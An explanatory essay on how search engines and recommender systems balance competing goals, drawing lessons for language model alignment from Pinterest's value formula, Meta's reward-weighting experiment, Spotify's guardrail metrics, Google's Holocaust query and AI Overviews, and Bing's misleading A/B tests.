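# What search and recommendation ranking shows about trade-offs in language model alignment

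## How rankers and language models combine several goals

A search engine takes a query and returns an ordered list of web pages. A recommender system picks videos, posts, songs or products for a person without a query, using records of what that person and others have done. Both are rankers, and both have to serve several objectives in one list. A search result should match the query and be up to date, reliable and safe to open. A video feed should hold a person's interest without filling up with near-copies of the same video, and the company that runs it also wants to sell advertising. Only one item can come first, so improving a list on one objective often makes it worse on another.

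Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, raise a similar problem. Their developers want answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, and that people like. Often one answer meets all these goals. But when someone shows the assistant a bad business plan and hopes for praise, they would like praise more than an honest answer. Alignment is the work of training a model to behave as its developers and users intend, and much of that work involves settling conflicts like this one.

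Companies that run rankers have been making trade-offs between goals for two decades, with live users to test on, and some of their formulas, experiments and failures are public. How much a developer can learn from them when training one language model towards several goals depends on how alike the two kinds of system are. The first thing to compare is where people set the balance between goals in each.

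### The ranking pipeline

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes four stages that narrow them to a short list. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation, also called retrieval, makes a quick selection from the rest using little computation. Ranking scores each candidate for this person at this moment, and re-ranking adjusts the order for other reasons, such as avoiding a run of posts from one source.

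Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to boards of their own, has published the middle of its pipeline in some detail. For each request, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, describe a system that retrieves about 2,000 candidates. A model then predicts several user actions for each one, such as a click or a save. A value formula turns those predictions into a single score:

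u(s, x; w) = w₁h₁(s, x) + w₂h₂(s, x) + … + wₘhₘ(s, x)

Here s is the request, x is the item, each h is the prediction for one kind of action, and each w is the weight Pinterest puts on that action. Pinterest shows the items with the highest scores.

Changing the weights can change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, one Pin has a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a save, and another has a 10% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a save. If a click counts 1 and a save counts 5, the first Pin scores 0.25 and the second 0.30, so the second ranks higher. If a save counts only 2, the scores become 0.22 and 0.18, so the first ranks higher.

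Clicks and saves are forms of engagement, meaning actions users take on an item. They are also proxy metrics, which platforms count because they cannot directly measure whether a Pin was worth someone's time. Many platforms add quality signals, such as scores for an item's reliability or toxicity, that do not depend on who is looking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It reports that the core of a ranker is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, like Pinterest's. The full formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

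A company sets the balance between its goals most visibly in the value formula, but retrieval sets part of that balance earlier, because the formula can only rank the items that retrieval keeps. Retrieval keeps a fixed number of candidates, and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes industrial systems that divide this number into shares for items likely to earn watch time, items likely to draw interactions, and new items with no history.

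Platforms also balance goals after scoring, when they re-rank items to account for diversity, fairness and monetization, according to *E2E-GRec* (2025). One practical reason to leave diversity until then is that the value formula scores items one at a time. Ten near-identical videos may each deserve a high score, even though a list of all ten would be repetitive.

### How developers train a language model

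Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue a passage but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it to imitate examples of good answers.

After that comes training against a judge. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, separates two kinds. The judge can be a program, such as a unit test that checks whether the model's code works. Or it can be a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's preferences. The second kind is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

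P(annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting version. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes fine-tuning, reward modeling and optimization as the early three-stage recipe; developers now run many more stages, and RLHF is one part of them.

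People set the balance between goals at several of these points, sometimes without realizing it. An example answer that politely declines a request reflects a judgement about when to decline, as does the guideline an annotator follows. When an annotator prefers a blunt, correct answer to a kind, vague one, they choose accuracy over tone but record only which answer they preferred. The reward model learns from that preference without the reasons for it.

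Developers make the balance explicit when they combine several reward signals and give each a weight, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment at Meta, whose assistant lets people put a heart, a "Love" reaction, on an answer. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it alongside two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on Love. In a live test, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

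This looks like Pinterest's formula, but each of Meta's reward models had its own set of prompts, so the weights divided the training among three tasks rather than combining three scores for the same answer.

A larger difference is that language models are trained directly to raise their reward, while rankers are not trained to raise their combined score. A ranker predicts what people will do, and engineers then apply a hand-written formula to the predictions. *The Case for RL-Aligned Ranking in RecSys*, a practitioner's essay by RecsysML + LLMs, draws this contrast and argues that rankers should copy language models here. Pinterest can change a weight in its formula without retraining its ranker, and change it back if the result is bad. Meta's weights shaped the language model itself during training, and each training run took 256 high-end processors one to two days. A ranker also chooses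 among items that already exist, whereas a language model can learn to write whatever the reward model overrates.

The two designs are becoming more similar. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) is a ranker built on a language model and trained to minimize a weighted sum of a ranking error, a language error and other terms, with weights that add up to 1.

### Weighted sums, constraints and the Pareto frontier

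Both pipelines rely on weighted sums, and a weighted sum has a blind spot that a small example brings out. Take three possible answers to one question, scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and then for safety:

- A scores (1, 0)
- B scores (0, 1)
- C scores (0.45, 0.45)

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that nothing dominates, so switching from one of them to another always does worse on at least one objective. For example, if the choice is among three language models, A may be more helpful than C but less safe, while B is safer than C but less helpful. None of the three dominates another, so all of them are on the frontier.

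If helpfulness has weight a and safety has weight b, with neither weight negative and at least one above zero, then A scores a, B scores b, and C scores 0.45(a + b). The larger of a and b is at least 0.5(a + b), so A or B beats C whatever the weights are. C comes closest when the weights are equal, but with both at 0.5 it still scores only 0.45, while A and B each score 0.5.

A constraint, by contrast, is a limit the system must meet no matter how well it does on other objectives. If the constraint is a score of at least 0.4 on each objective, A and B fail and C passes.

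The engineering textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* uses a plot to explain why no choice of weights selects C. When the options are plotted with one objective on each axis, the weights fix the slope of a straight line, and the best option is the last one the line touches as it moves outward. C sits in a dent behind the straight line from A to B, so the moving line always passes C before it reaches the last option. The chapter favours a method that sets limits on all the objectives but one and then optimizes the remaining one. This method can select options in dents, and a limit is easier to choose than a weight because it is in the objective's own units. However, limits can rule out every option, which weights cannot do. In the example, no option meets a requirement of 0.5 on each objective.

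However, a system that can choose at random can pick A or B with equal probability, and the average result is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates C. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version for reinforcement learning. Positive weights can reach every point on the frontier when random mixing is available, but can miss some when the system must pick one action outright. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a weighted sum might seem to be enough for them.

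The coin toss does so only on average. Half of its answers are not safe at all and the other half are unhelpful, so it is no use to a developer who wants every answer to be tolerably safe. Adjusting the weights is also a poor way to control the balance in this case. With equal weights, every mixture of A and B scores the same, so nothing favours the even mixture. Changing the weights to 0.51 and 0.49 makes A alone the best choice.

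It is less clear how often real trade-offs have dents like this. *ParetoHqD* (2025) says only that they may arise in language model alignment. They matter less for rankers in any case, because a ranker returns a list, while a chat assistant usually gives one answer. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, C scores 0.45, behind A but well ahead of B, so a ranker would still list it second.

### Testing a change on users

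The standard way to test a choice of weights is an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions of a system and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The team also has to decide beforehand on an overall evaluation criterion, the metric or combination of metrics that determines which version wins.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) describes Spotify's rule, which uses two kinds of metric. Success metrics are those a team hopes to improve, and at least one must show a statistically significant gain. Guardrail metrics must not get worse by more than a set amount, and all of them must pass. A team that already intends to launch and only wants to check that nothing breaks can use guardrails alone. Across Spotify's last 1,296 experiments, the median was two success metrics and four guardrails.

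A change passes a guardrail only if the data show that any fall in the metric is smaller than the set margin. This is stricter than checking that no fall was detected, since a small experiment misses most falls. An earlier account of Spotify's system, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), reports using the weaker check for success metrics because the stricter one would require non-technical staff to specify another margin.

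A guardrail is a constraint on launches. Under Spotify's rule, no gain in listening can make up for a failed guardrail, whereas in a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another. But a guardrail limits only the loss from each launch, so losses just under the limit could add up to a considerable loss over twenty launches.

A/B tests for launches typically run for one or two weeks, but some effects take much longer to appear. When the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements people heard, the effect after a year could be more than double the effect after two months (*Evaluating for the long term*, 2026). Platforms therefore keep holdouts, groups of users who don't receive a change for months or years, so that they can keep comparing them with users who do.

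In one Facebook holdout experiment, the early result later reversed. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality signals in its ranking formula, which mostly meant less protection from clickbait and from pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, so a team that judged by the first month would have removed the quality signals. After two years, however, these users were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from leaked company documents and the second from a 2023 book. They don't give a size for the later drop, so the reversal is better established than its size.

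The drawback of a holdout is that it keeps some people on what may be the worse version. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, says that many teams run one for a long time and then end it without having learned anything. It recommends a holdout mainly where there is good reason to expect people's responses to change over time, for instance because a new feature takes a while to discover.

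### Four meanings of "maximize"

People often say that a platform maximizes engagement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could mean four things, depending on the level at which one looks:

| Level | What it is for | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Overall target for the company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, how often people see content that breaks the rules |
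| Holdback goal | Team target over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout | Change in daily active users, in items seen, in quality |
| Launch metric | Deciding whether a change goes out, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, in items seen, in quality |
| Value formula | Ordering the items in each list | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

A company can rank by predicted clicks because it wants people to come back next month. It then maximizes clicks as a means to the higher-level goal of return visits, which works only if more clicks lead to more return visits.

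Platforms would like to know which weights in the value formula most improve long-term retention, meaning whether people keep using the service, but the workshop found no agreed method. Experiments are trustworthy, but each has to be large and long, so a company can test only a few combinations of weights. Records of ordinary use are plentiful but less reliable, because people who comment a lot differ from those who don't in ways that also affect whether they stay. Companies choose weights anyway, and sometimes the choice backfires, as with Facebook's 2018 change to reward meaningful interactions.

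The same levels apply to language models. In Meta's experiment, the lowest level is the reward model's predictions of Love reactions, the launch metric is the actual rate of Love reactions in a live test, and the goal above it is retention. Han and colleagues checked both links between these levels. The link between predictions and the launch metric looked strong, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the assistant. However, none of those versions had been trained to earn Love reactions, and the predictions may be less accurate for a model that has learned to raise the predicted rate.

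The evidence for the upper link is weaker. Among new users, a Love rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after adjustment for factors such as the number of prompts sent. People who like the assistant from the start are probably more likely to give hearts and to come back, so this association cannot show that an assistant which earns more hearts keeps more users.

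## Google Search: relevance, freshness and reliability

Meta could count how often people reacted to its assistant with a heart, but it couldn't measure whether an answer had helped them. Google has the same problem with search results. Someone who looks up the symptoms of a heart attack and leaves the page after ten seconds may have found what they needed or may have given up. Google therefore relies on two proxies, the judgements of paid raters and the clicks of ordinary users.

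### Ratings and clicks

Raters work from Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), a manual of more than 180 pages, and mostly give two kinds of rating. Page Quality, which runs from Lowest to Highest, measures how well a page achieves its purpose and whether the people behind it have the experience, expertise and reputation that the subject calls for. Needs Met measures how well a result fits a query, on a scale from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets.

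A page can rate high for quality but low for how well it helps the searcher. In one of Google's examples, a person in Jacksonville, Florida, searches for "target", the name of a store chain. A page on the chain's website that sells one type of women's trousers gets a high quality rating because the store is reputable, but it barely helps the searcher, who probably wants the home page or a nearby branch.

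Google sets a stricter quality standard for what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could seriously harm someone's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society, including elections and trust in public institutions. Google treats this as a matter of degree. Evacuation routes for a tsunami clearly qualify, an ordinary weather forecast may, and the winners of a music award don't. For borderline topics, raters ask whether a careful person would look for an expert to avoid harm, as with when to go to the emergency room, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend, as with how often to replace a toothbrush.

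Google uses ratings to measure how well its search engine is working, and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results that it can use to improve the engine. No single rating moves a page up or down. In May 2026, Google's John Mueller repeated that the guidelines are not a guide to ranking. Search Engine Roundtable (2026), a trade news site, replied that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank.

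Raters can cover only a tiny sample of the billions of searches people make each day, but clicks cover far more. Much of what outsiders know about Google's use of clicks comes from the US government's antitrust case against the company. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified in 2023 about a system called Navboost, which uses 13 months of records of what people clicked after each query. In a 2016 internal presentation that became a trial exhibit, Google staff admitted that the company had little ability to understand documents directly and instead watched how people reacted to them and memorized the reactions.

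Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collects in 13 months. In his September 2025 decision on remedies, he ordered Google to share some of this data with competitors. He also described a Google ranking model trained on raters' scores and 70 days of search logs. Raters therefore influence ranking by providing training data for a model that then scores every page.

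Raters partly make up for the weaknesses of clicks. People click on titles that look promising, and a false or lurid title can look as promising as an honest one. Rare queries also produce few clicks to learn from. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarized, several participants had found that engaging items tended to be of lower quality, and that this tendency was stronger for political and health content. They were talking mainly about social media feeds, but if search clicks behave in the same way, they are least trustworthy on the topics for which Google asks its raters to be strictest.

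### Freshness as a goal for some queries only

How much a page's age matters depends on its subject. A report on Los Angeles traffic is useless a day later, and Google tells raters to mark it accordingly. A page giving Franklin D. Roosevelt's date of birth needs no update. Age can matter even for a general query such as "arthritis", where one of Google's examples treats a 2006 article as extremely stale and potentially dangerous because treatments change. Staleness mainly lowers a page's Needs Met rating, so a newspaper's archive can keep a high Page Quality rating for decades.

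A fixed bonus for recent pages would therefore improve results for traffic reports but harm other searches, for example by ranking a new page about Roosevelt above a better old one. The ranker first has to detect whether the person wants something recent. Yahoo, then a large search company, built a system that did this. *Towards Recency Ranking in Web Search* (Dong, 2010) presents the research, and *Incorporating recency in network search using machine learning* (Dong, Chang and colleagues, 2014), a patent that Yahoo filed in 2009, sets out the steps.

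The first step is to detect time-sensitive queries. The system builds a statistical model of the searches people are making in the current period, such as the past hour, and similar models for earlier periods: the hour before, and the same hour on the previous day, in the previous week and in the previous month. Each model gives a probability P for any query q. The query's "buzz" is the largest rise in the logarithm of that probability:

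buzz(q) = max over earlier periods i of [log P(q | now) − log P(q | period i)]

News of the swine flu epidemic broke in late April 2009. If, to use invented figures, the query "swine flu" rose from one in 10 million searches a month earlier to one in 10,000, it became 1,000 times as common, and its buzz was the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. "French red wine", equally common in both months, would score about 0. Because the formula takes the largest rise, "swine flu" would keep its high score for days after the first reports, when it was no more common than an hour earlier but still far more common than a month earlier.

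The system calculates the same kind of score from newly published pages and from searches that return news articles. It then combines the three scores in a weighted sum and treats a query as time-sensitive if the total passes a threshold. To choose the weights and the threshold, Dong and colleagues propose asking people to judge a set of queries, perhaps 2,000, on the day they come in. The judges can't rely on a surge in searches alone. When an actor dies, for example, searches for the actor's old films go up, but the people searching have little use for pages written that morning.

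The second step changes what counts as a good result. Human editors grade each page for a time-sensitive query as perfect, excellent, good, fair or bad, at first ignoring its age. Then they lower the grade by one step if the page is somewhat outdated, or by two if it is very outdated or useless. They can also raise it for a page with the latest information. For someone searching for "swine flu" a week after the first reports, three invented pages might come out like this:

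| Page | Grade ignoring age | Adjustment | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report of the outbreak, now a week old | Excellent | Down one | Good |
| This morning's update, with less background | Good | Up one | Excellent |
| History of the 1976 swine flu outbreak | Good | Down two | Bad |

The first report would have kept its grade of "excellent" if the search had been made a week earlier. The right grade depends on when someone searches, so editors have to judge pages soon after the query arrives, and the system stores the query time with each grade.

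Most pages carry no reliable date, so a ranker then learns to predict the final grades from clues to a page's age. These include any dates in the text, when Yahoo's software first found a link to the page, and any unusual burst of clicks. When a date is missing, the system enters a very large age, such as 10 million days, because a zero would make the page look new. Yahoo's search engine can then use this ranker for time-sensitive queries and an ordinary one for the rest, which in effect gives freshness weight only in time-sensitive searches.

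In one set of 1,888 time-sensitive pages, editors left 1,259 grades unchanged, lowered 534 by one step and lowered 95 by two. Most pages that kept their grade were less than 10 days old, and most of those that lost one step were less than 60 days old. The editors evidently responded to age consistently. But these counts describe the training data and don't measure whether people who searched on Yahoo were happier with the results.

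Dong and colleagues liked this method because it combines relevance and freshness into one grade, so the ranker optimizes only one thing. It also records the original grade and the adjustment separately, so engineers can see how much relevance the editors gave up for freshness. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers usually leaves no such record. But the rule is crude, since one or two steps may be too harsh for some pages and too mild for others. The inventors concede this, though they found the rule suitable for most pages.

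In November 2011, Google changed its ranking to show more recent pages for queries that call for them. *Giving you fresher, more recent search results* (2011) described three kinds of such queries: those about breaking news, those about recurring events such as elections, and those about things that change often, such as camera reviews. For other queries, such as one for a tomato sauce recipe, a page could be a few years old and still be useful. Google first said the change affected about 35% of searches, then explained four days later that this counted every search with at least one different result on the page. By its usual standard, which counts only changes an average user would notice, the figure was 6% to 10%. Both figures measure how many searches changed, and Google published no figure for how much better the new results were.

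### The Holocaust query

In December 2016, Google's first result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page denying that it had. The page was from Stormfront, an American neo-Nazi website, and was titled as a list of ten reasons why the Holocaust didn't happen, Fortune (2016) reported on December 12. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Did the Holocaust happen’?* reported that it ranked above Wikipedia's article and a page of common questions from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

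Reliable pages about the Holocaust were plentiful, but few matched the wording of the query. Historians and museums write about how the genocide happened, who carried it out and who died. They rarely write about *whether* it happened, because that isn't in doubt, but deniers often do. So a ranker that matches pages to the question will tend to return deniers' pages. Popularity may have made things worse, since shocked readers as well as sympathetic ones click on and link to a page like Stormfront's, though Google never published the signals behind this result. In 2018 the researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd popularized the term "data void" for searches like this one, which few good pages match.

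Ordinary testing could miss the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ranker scores each page as relevance plus w times reliability, both measured from 0 to 1. For "did the Holocaust happen", the denial page has a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0, and the museum's page has 0.5 and 1. The museum's page ranks first only if w is above 0.4. For "Holocaust history", the museum's page is more relevant than the denial page, so it ranks first even if w is 0. If most test queries are of this second kind, engineers will see little benefit from a large w.

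They will also see its drawbacks. Suppose w is 0.5, which puts the museum ahead by 1.0 to 0.9. Someone then searches for how to silence a squeaky hinge. An amateur's exact answer on a forum scores 0.8 for relevance and 0.2 for reliability, for a total of 0.9. A manufacturer's vague page scores 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.95, so it ranks higher. This is a reason to give reliability more weight on topics where mistakes do serious harm, and less elsewhere. No weight helps if retrieval finds no reliable page.

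Google at first tried to solve the problem without singling out Stormfront. A spokesperson told Fortune (2016) on December 20 that the company had improved its algorithm to bring up more credible pages, and that it preferred systemic changes to demoting individual sites. The results were erratic. According to Search Engine Land's *Google’s top results for ‘Did the Holocaust happen’ now expunged*, the museum's page moved into first place, just ahead of Stormfront's, but not consistently. Within days Stormfront's page had dropped out of the top results page, although Google had not banned the site. It later returned, and Mic's *Did the Holocaust happen?* found denial sites back at the top on January 10, 2017.

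Google made broader changes in April 2017. Ben Gomes, then a vice president of engineering, announced that the company had adjusted its signals to favour authoritative pages and demote low-quality ones, so that results like those for the Holocaust query would be less likely. He said about 0.25% of daily searches returned offensive or clearly misleading content that people weren't looking for. That share would barely change an average, but it amounts to millions of searches a day. Google also gave raters more detailed instructions for flagging such results. In 2019 it said that its systems give more weight to authoritativeness when they detect a "Your Money or Your Life" query. YouTube, which Google owns, likewise scores videos for how authoritative or sensational they are.

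The current guidelines address the underlying conflict with a rule that is closer to a constraint. They accept hateful or harmful results only if the wording of the search makes clear that the person wants them and no other reading is reasonable. For example, a search for Stormfront by name should still return that site, but a search asking whether the Holocaust happened should return a Holocaust museum's site.

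Authority is itself a proxy. Raters judge it partly by looking up a site's reputation, which puts a small site with accurate information but no reputation at a disadvantage. Gomes gave a figure for how common the problem was, but Google's announcement included no figure for how much the changes had reduced it.

### AI Overviews

Google ran into the data void problem again in May 2024, when it began showing AI Overviews to people in the United States. These are answers that a language model writes using search results, and Google places them above the usual list. Within days, users were sharing bad ones. One recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, an idea taken from an old joke on Reddit. Another suggested eating at least one small rock a day, which came from a satirical article in The Onion.

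Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave the company's account on May 30. She wrote that some of the most widely shared screenshots were fake and that others came from nonsensical searches intended to produce errors. Before the screenshots spread, hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat or written seriously about the question. A geological software company had republished the Onion article, so the answer linked to a page that matched the question. In other cases, the system had treated sarcastic forum posts as advice or misinterpreted the language of a web page. Reid attributed most of the errors to bad pages or misinterpretation of pages, rather than to the model making things up.

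The defence is plausible for the rocks answer, and it makes the case more like the one in 2016, because ranking by relevance again led to the only kind of page that matched. The form of the result had changed, though. In a ranked list, a joke appears under the name of the site that published it, with other pages below for comparison. An AI Overview presents the joke as a plain statement from Google. Because it gives only one answer, a bad source can do more harm there than in third place on a list.

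Reid listed more than a dozen changes. Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries and reduced its use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead. It also restricted when AI Overviews appear. It aimed not to show them for hard news, where freshness and accuracy matter most, and it tightened its rules for health queries. The ranker can therefore show no written answer and leave people with the list of results, an option that a weighted sum of page scores lacks.

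Reid also reported that AI Overviews broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. This figure doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong, because content policies cover things like dangerous or hateful material, and an answer can be wrong without breaking them.

In March 2025 Google announced that AI Overviews would cover thousands more health topics, crediting improvements in its models. That September it added examples of AI Overviews to the rater guidelines and revised its definitions of high-stakes topics. Google told Search Engine Land that this was a minor update (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*).

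The most serious criticism so far came in January 2026, when the Guardian showed AI Overviews on medical questions to health charities and other experts. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK said this was the opposite of the right advice and could leave patients too weak for treatment. Another listed normal ranges for liver blood tests with little context and no allowance for age or sex, so someone with serious liver disease might wrongly conclude they were healthy.

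Google replied that some of the examples came from incomplete screenshots, and that the answers linked to reputable sources and advised people to seek expert help. After its own clinicians reviewed the examples, it said that in many cases the information was not inaccurate. Both sides may be right about the liver tests. Because the normal range varies between patients, each number could match a reputable page and still mislead a particular patient, and checking each statement against its source would not catch the problem.

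In the same month, SE Ranking, a company that sells search marketing software, studied the sources that AI Overviews cited for about 50,000 health searches in Germany. YouTube accounted for roughly 4% of citations, more than any other website. Google objected that hospitals and doctors also publish on YouTube. The objection is fair, because counting citations by website doesn't separate a surgeon's lecture from an influencer's advice. The Guardian's cases are stronger evidence because experts examined the actual answers, but reporters selected those cases, so they don't show how often health answers are wrong.

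Soon after the first Guardian report, Google removed the AI Overviews for two of the liver test questions. When reporters tried slightly different wordings of the same questions, AI Overviews still appeared.

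## Bing and Google experiments in which short tests misled

Search companies use A/B tests to judge a change across millions of searches. These tests help only if the metric used to judge the change goes up when search improves. At Microsoft, a bug made search results worse, but two of the company's most important search metrics went up.

### The Bing bug

Around 2012, the two top-level goals of Microsoft's Bing were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave one group of users very poor results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

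Both increases came from failed searches. People who didn't find what they wanted tried another query, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked more relevant next to bad results. By these two metrics, making Bing's search results worse counted as an improvement. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

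To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of searches that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The following invented figures show how the total can rise while people come back less often:

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
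| Good ranker | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Bad ranker, first month | 1,000 | 9 | 2.5 | 22,500 |
| Bad ranker, later month | 1,000 | 7 | 2.5 | 17,500 |

In the first month, total queries rise by 12.5% even though sessions per user fall by 10%. Total queries drop below their starting level only when users have fewer than eight sessions a month, and a two-week test would end long before then.

An A/B test can't use the first factor, the number of users, because the experimenters decide how many users each group gets. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a fall may mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues want it to fall, but only if people complete their tasks, which is hard to observe. Satisfied people come back more often, so Bing made the remaining factor, sessions per user, a key part of its overall evaluation criterion. Revenue could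 still count in a product's favour, but not if raising it reduced visits.

Google faced a similar temptation in 2019. In an email that the US Department of Justice released as a trial exhibit, managers declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over search revenue and listed slow growth in queries as one cause. Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote that Google could easily raise queries in "user negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction. Search Engine Land reported that he later testified Google would never do these things. According to Gizmodo, Gomes never sent his email, but he and the head of advertising agreed to replace the query count with a measure of groups of queries. If a group covers one task, someone who has to rephrase a search three times no longer counts for more than someone who succeeds at once.

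Splitting a metric into its parts also helps when a good change looks bad. In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) describe a test in which Microsoft moved a block of links higher on the MSN home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the number of times it was displayed rose by 200%, so its click-through rate, the share of displays that led to a click, fell by 40%. Revenue went up. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the numerator and denominator of any ratio alongside the ratio itself.

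### Why sessions per user is hard to use

For most metrics, a longer test gives a more precise answer because more users enter it. Sessions per user is an exception. The margin of error on a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √(number of users)

As a test runs longer, it includes more users, which narrows the margin of error. But the gap between heavy and light users also widens, so the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. In Bing's data, these two effects almost cancelled out over 31 days. A team that wants a more precise result therefore has to test the change on more people each day, which leaves fewer for other experiments.

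The metric also leaves out new users. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better search engine will attract more users, but comparing two groups of existing users can't confirm that.

Habits can also outlast the change that caused them. In one experiment, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour still hadn't fully returned to normal. Bing reused the same groups of users in later experiments, so the after-effects of one test could distort the next. The remedy was to randomly regroup users for each experiment.

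### A deliberately worse ranker

The Bing bug was an accident, but Microsoft researchers also made search worse on purpose to see how people would react. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, report a 47-day experiment with 2.2 million users in early 2011. They don't name the search engine, but *Evaluating for the long term* identifies it as Bing. About half the users kept the normal ranker, and the rest got an older, simpler one. For the query "yahoo email", the old ranker put Yahoo's home page first, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia page. Almost every query had at least one different result in the top ten, though many kept the same top three.

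The researchers expected people to visit less within days, but sessions per user rose for three days before starting to fall, and the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Song and colleagues think people at first worked harder to complete their searches. The 30-minute rule may have contributed, since giving up and trying again an hour later counts as two sessions. Some of the rise may also have been chance. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of landing outside the 95% range for a three-week test.

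Over the whole experiment, users with the old, worse ranker searched on an average of 4.500 days, 0.3% fewer than the 4.515 days for the others, and there was no sign that more of them left for good. To see how bad results affected people, the researchers picked out about 450 queries for which the old ranker's top three results were much worse, then followed some 5,000 users in each group who first made one of these queries after the third week. Among these users, sessions fell by 5% within a few days and by as much as 20% later.

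The various signals were not equally useful:

| Signal | What happened | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Query success: a click followed by more than 30 seconds on the page | Fell at once | Early and correct |
| Unique queries per session | Rose by over 2% on the first day | Early, if read as extra effort; misleading, if read as extra demand |
| Sessions per user | Rose for three days, then fell | Wrong at first, correct later |
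| Click-through rate, among users who got the worst results | Fell in the first week, then recovered | Correct at first, misleading later |

The recovery in the last row came from a change in what these users searched for, not from better results. Before they saw the bad results, about 40% of their queries were navigational, meaning searches for a particular site, such as "facebook". By day 40, 64% were. People had stopped trusting the search engine with hard questions and were mostly giving it easy ones, which it could still answer. A team that watched only the click-through rate would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

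Song and colleagues then trained models to predict whether each person would search more or less often in the following week. A model given only the number of sessions a person had in past weeks was about as accurate as chance. Adding information on clicks improved accuracy considerably, and a model with 60 features was right 72% of the time. The number of clicks and the length of sessions were among the most informative features, while the number of sessions wasn't in the top 15. For an individual, signs of a successful search predicted future visits better than past visits did. They advised against celebrating a good result in the first few days.

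### How people learn to ignore advertisements

Advertising poses a similar problem for a search engine, because extra advertisements raise revenue immediately but may gradually make people less likely to click on them. In a hypothetical example, a search engine shows 10% more advertisements and its revenue rises by 10%. If people then become 12% less likely to click on each one, revenue ends up about 3% below where it started (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968).

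Google's researchers call this learned reluctance "ads blindness" and its opposite "ads sightedness". The learned effect is hard to measure because the immediate effect of showing more ads is much larger and shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, describes two ways to isolate the learned effect.

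One way to measure what users learn during a test is to end it by showing everyone the same page. For example, after one group has seen extra advertisements for three months and the other has seen the usual number, Google shows both groups the usual number. Any difference in how often the groups click must then come from what users learned during those three months. The drawback is that the team finds out nothing until the test is over.

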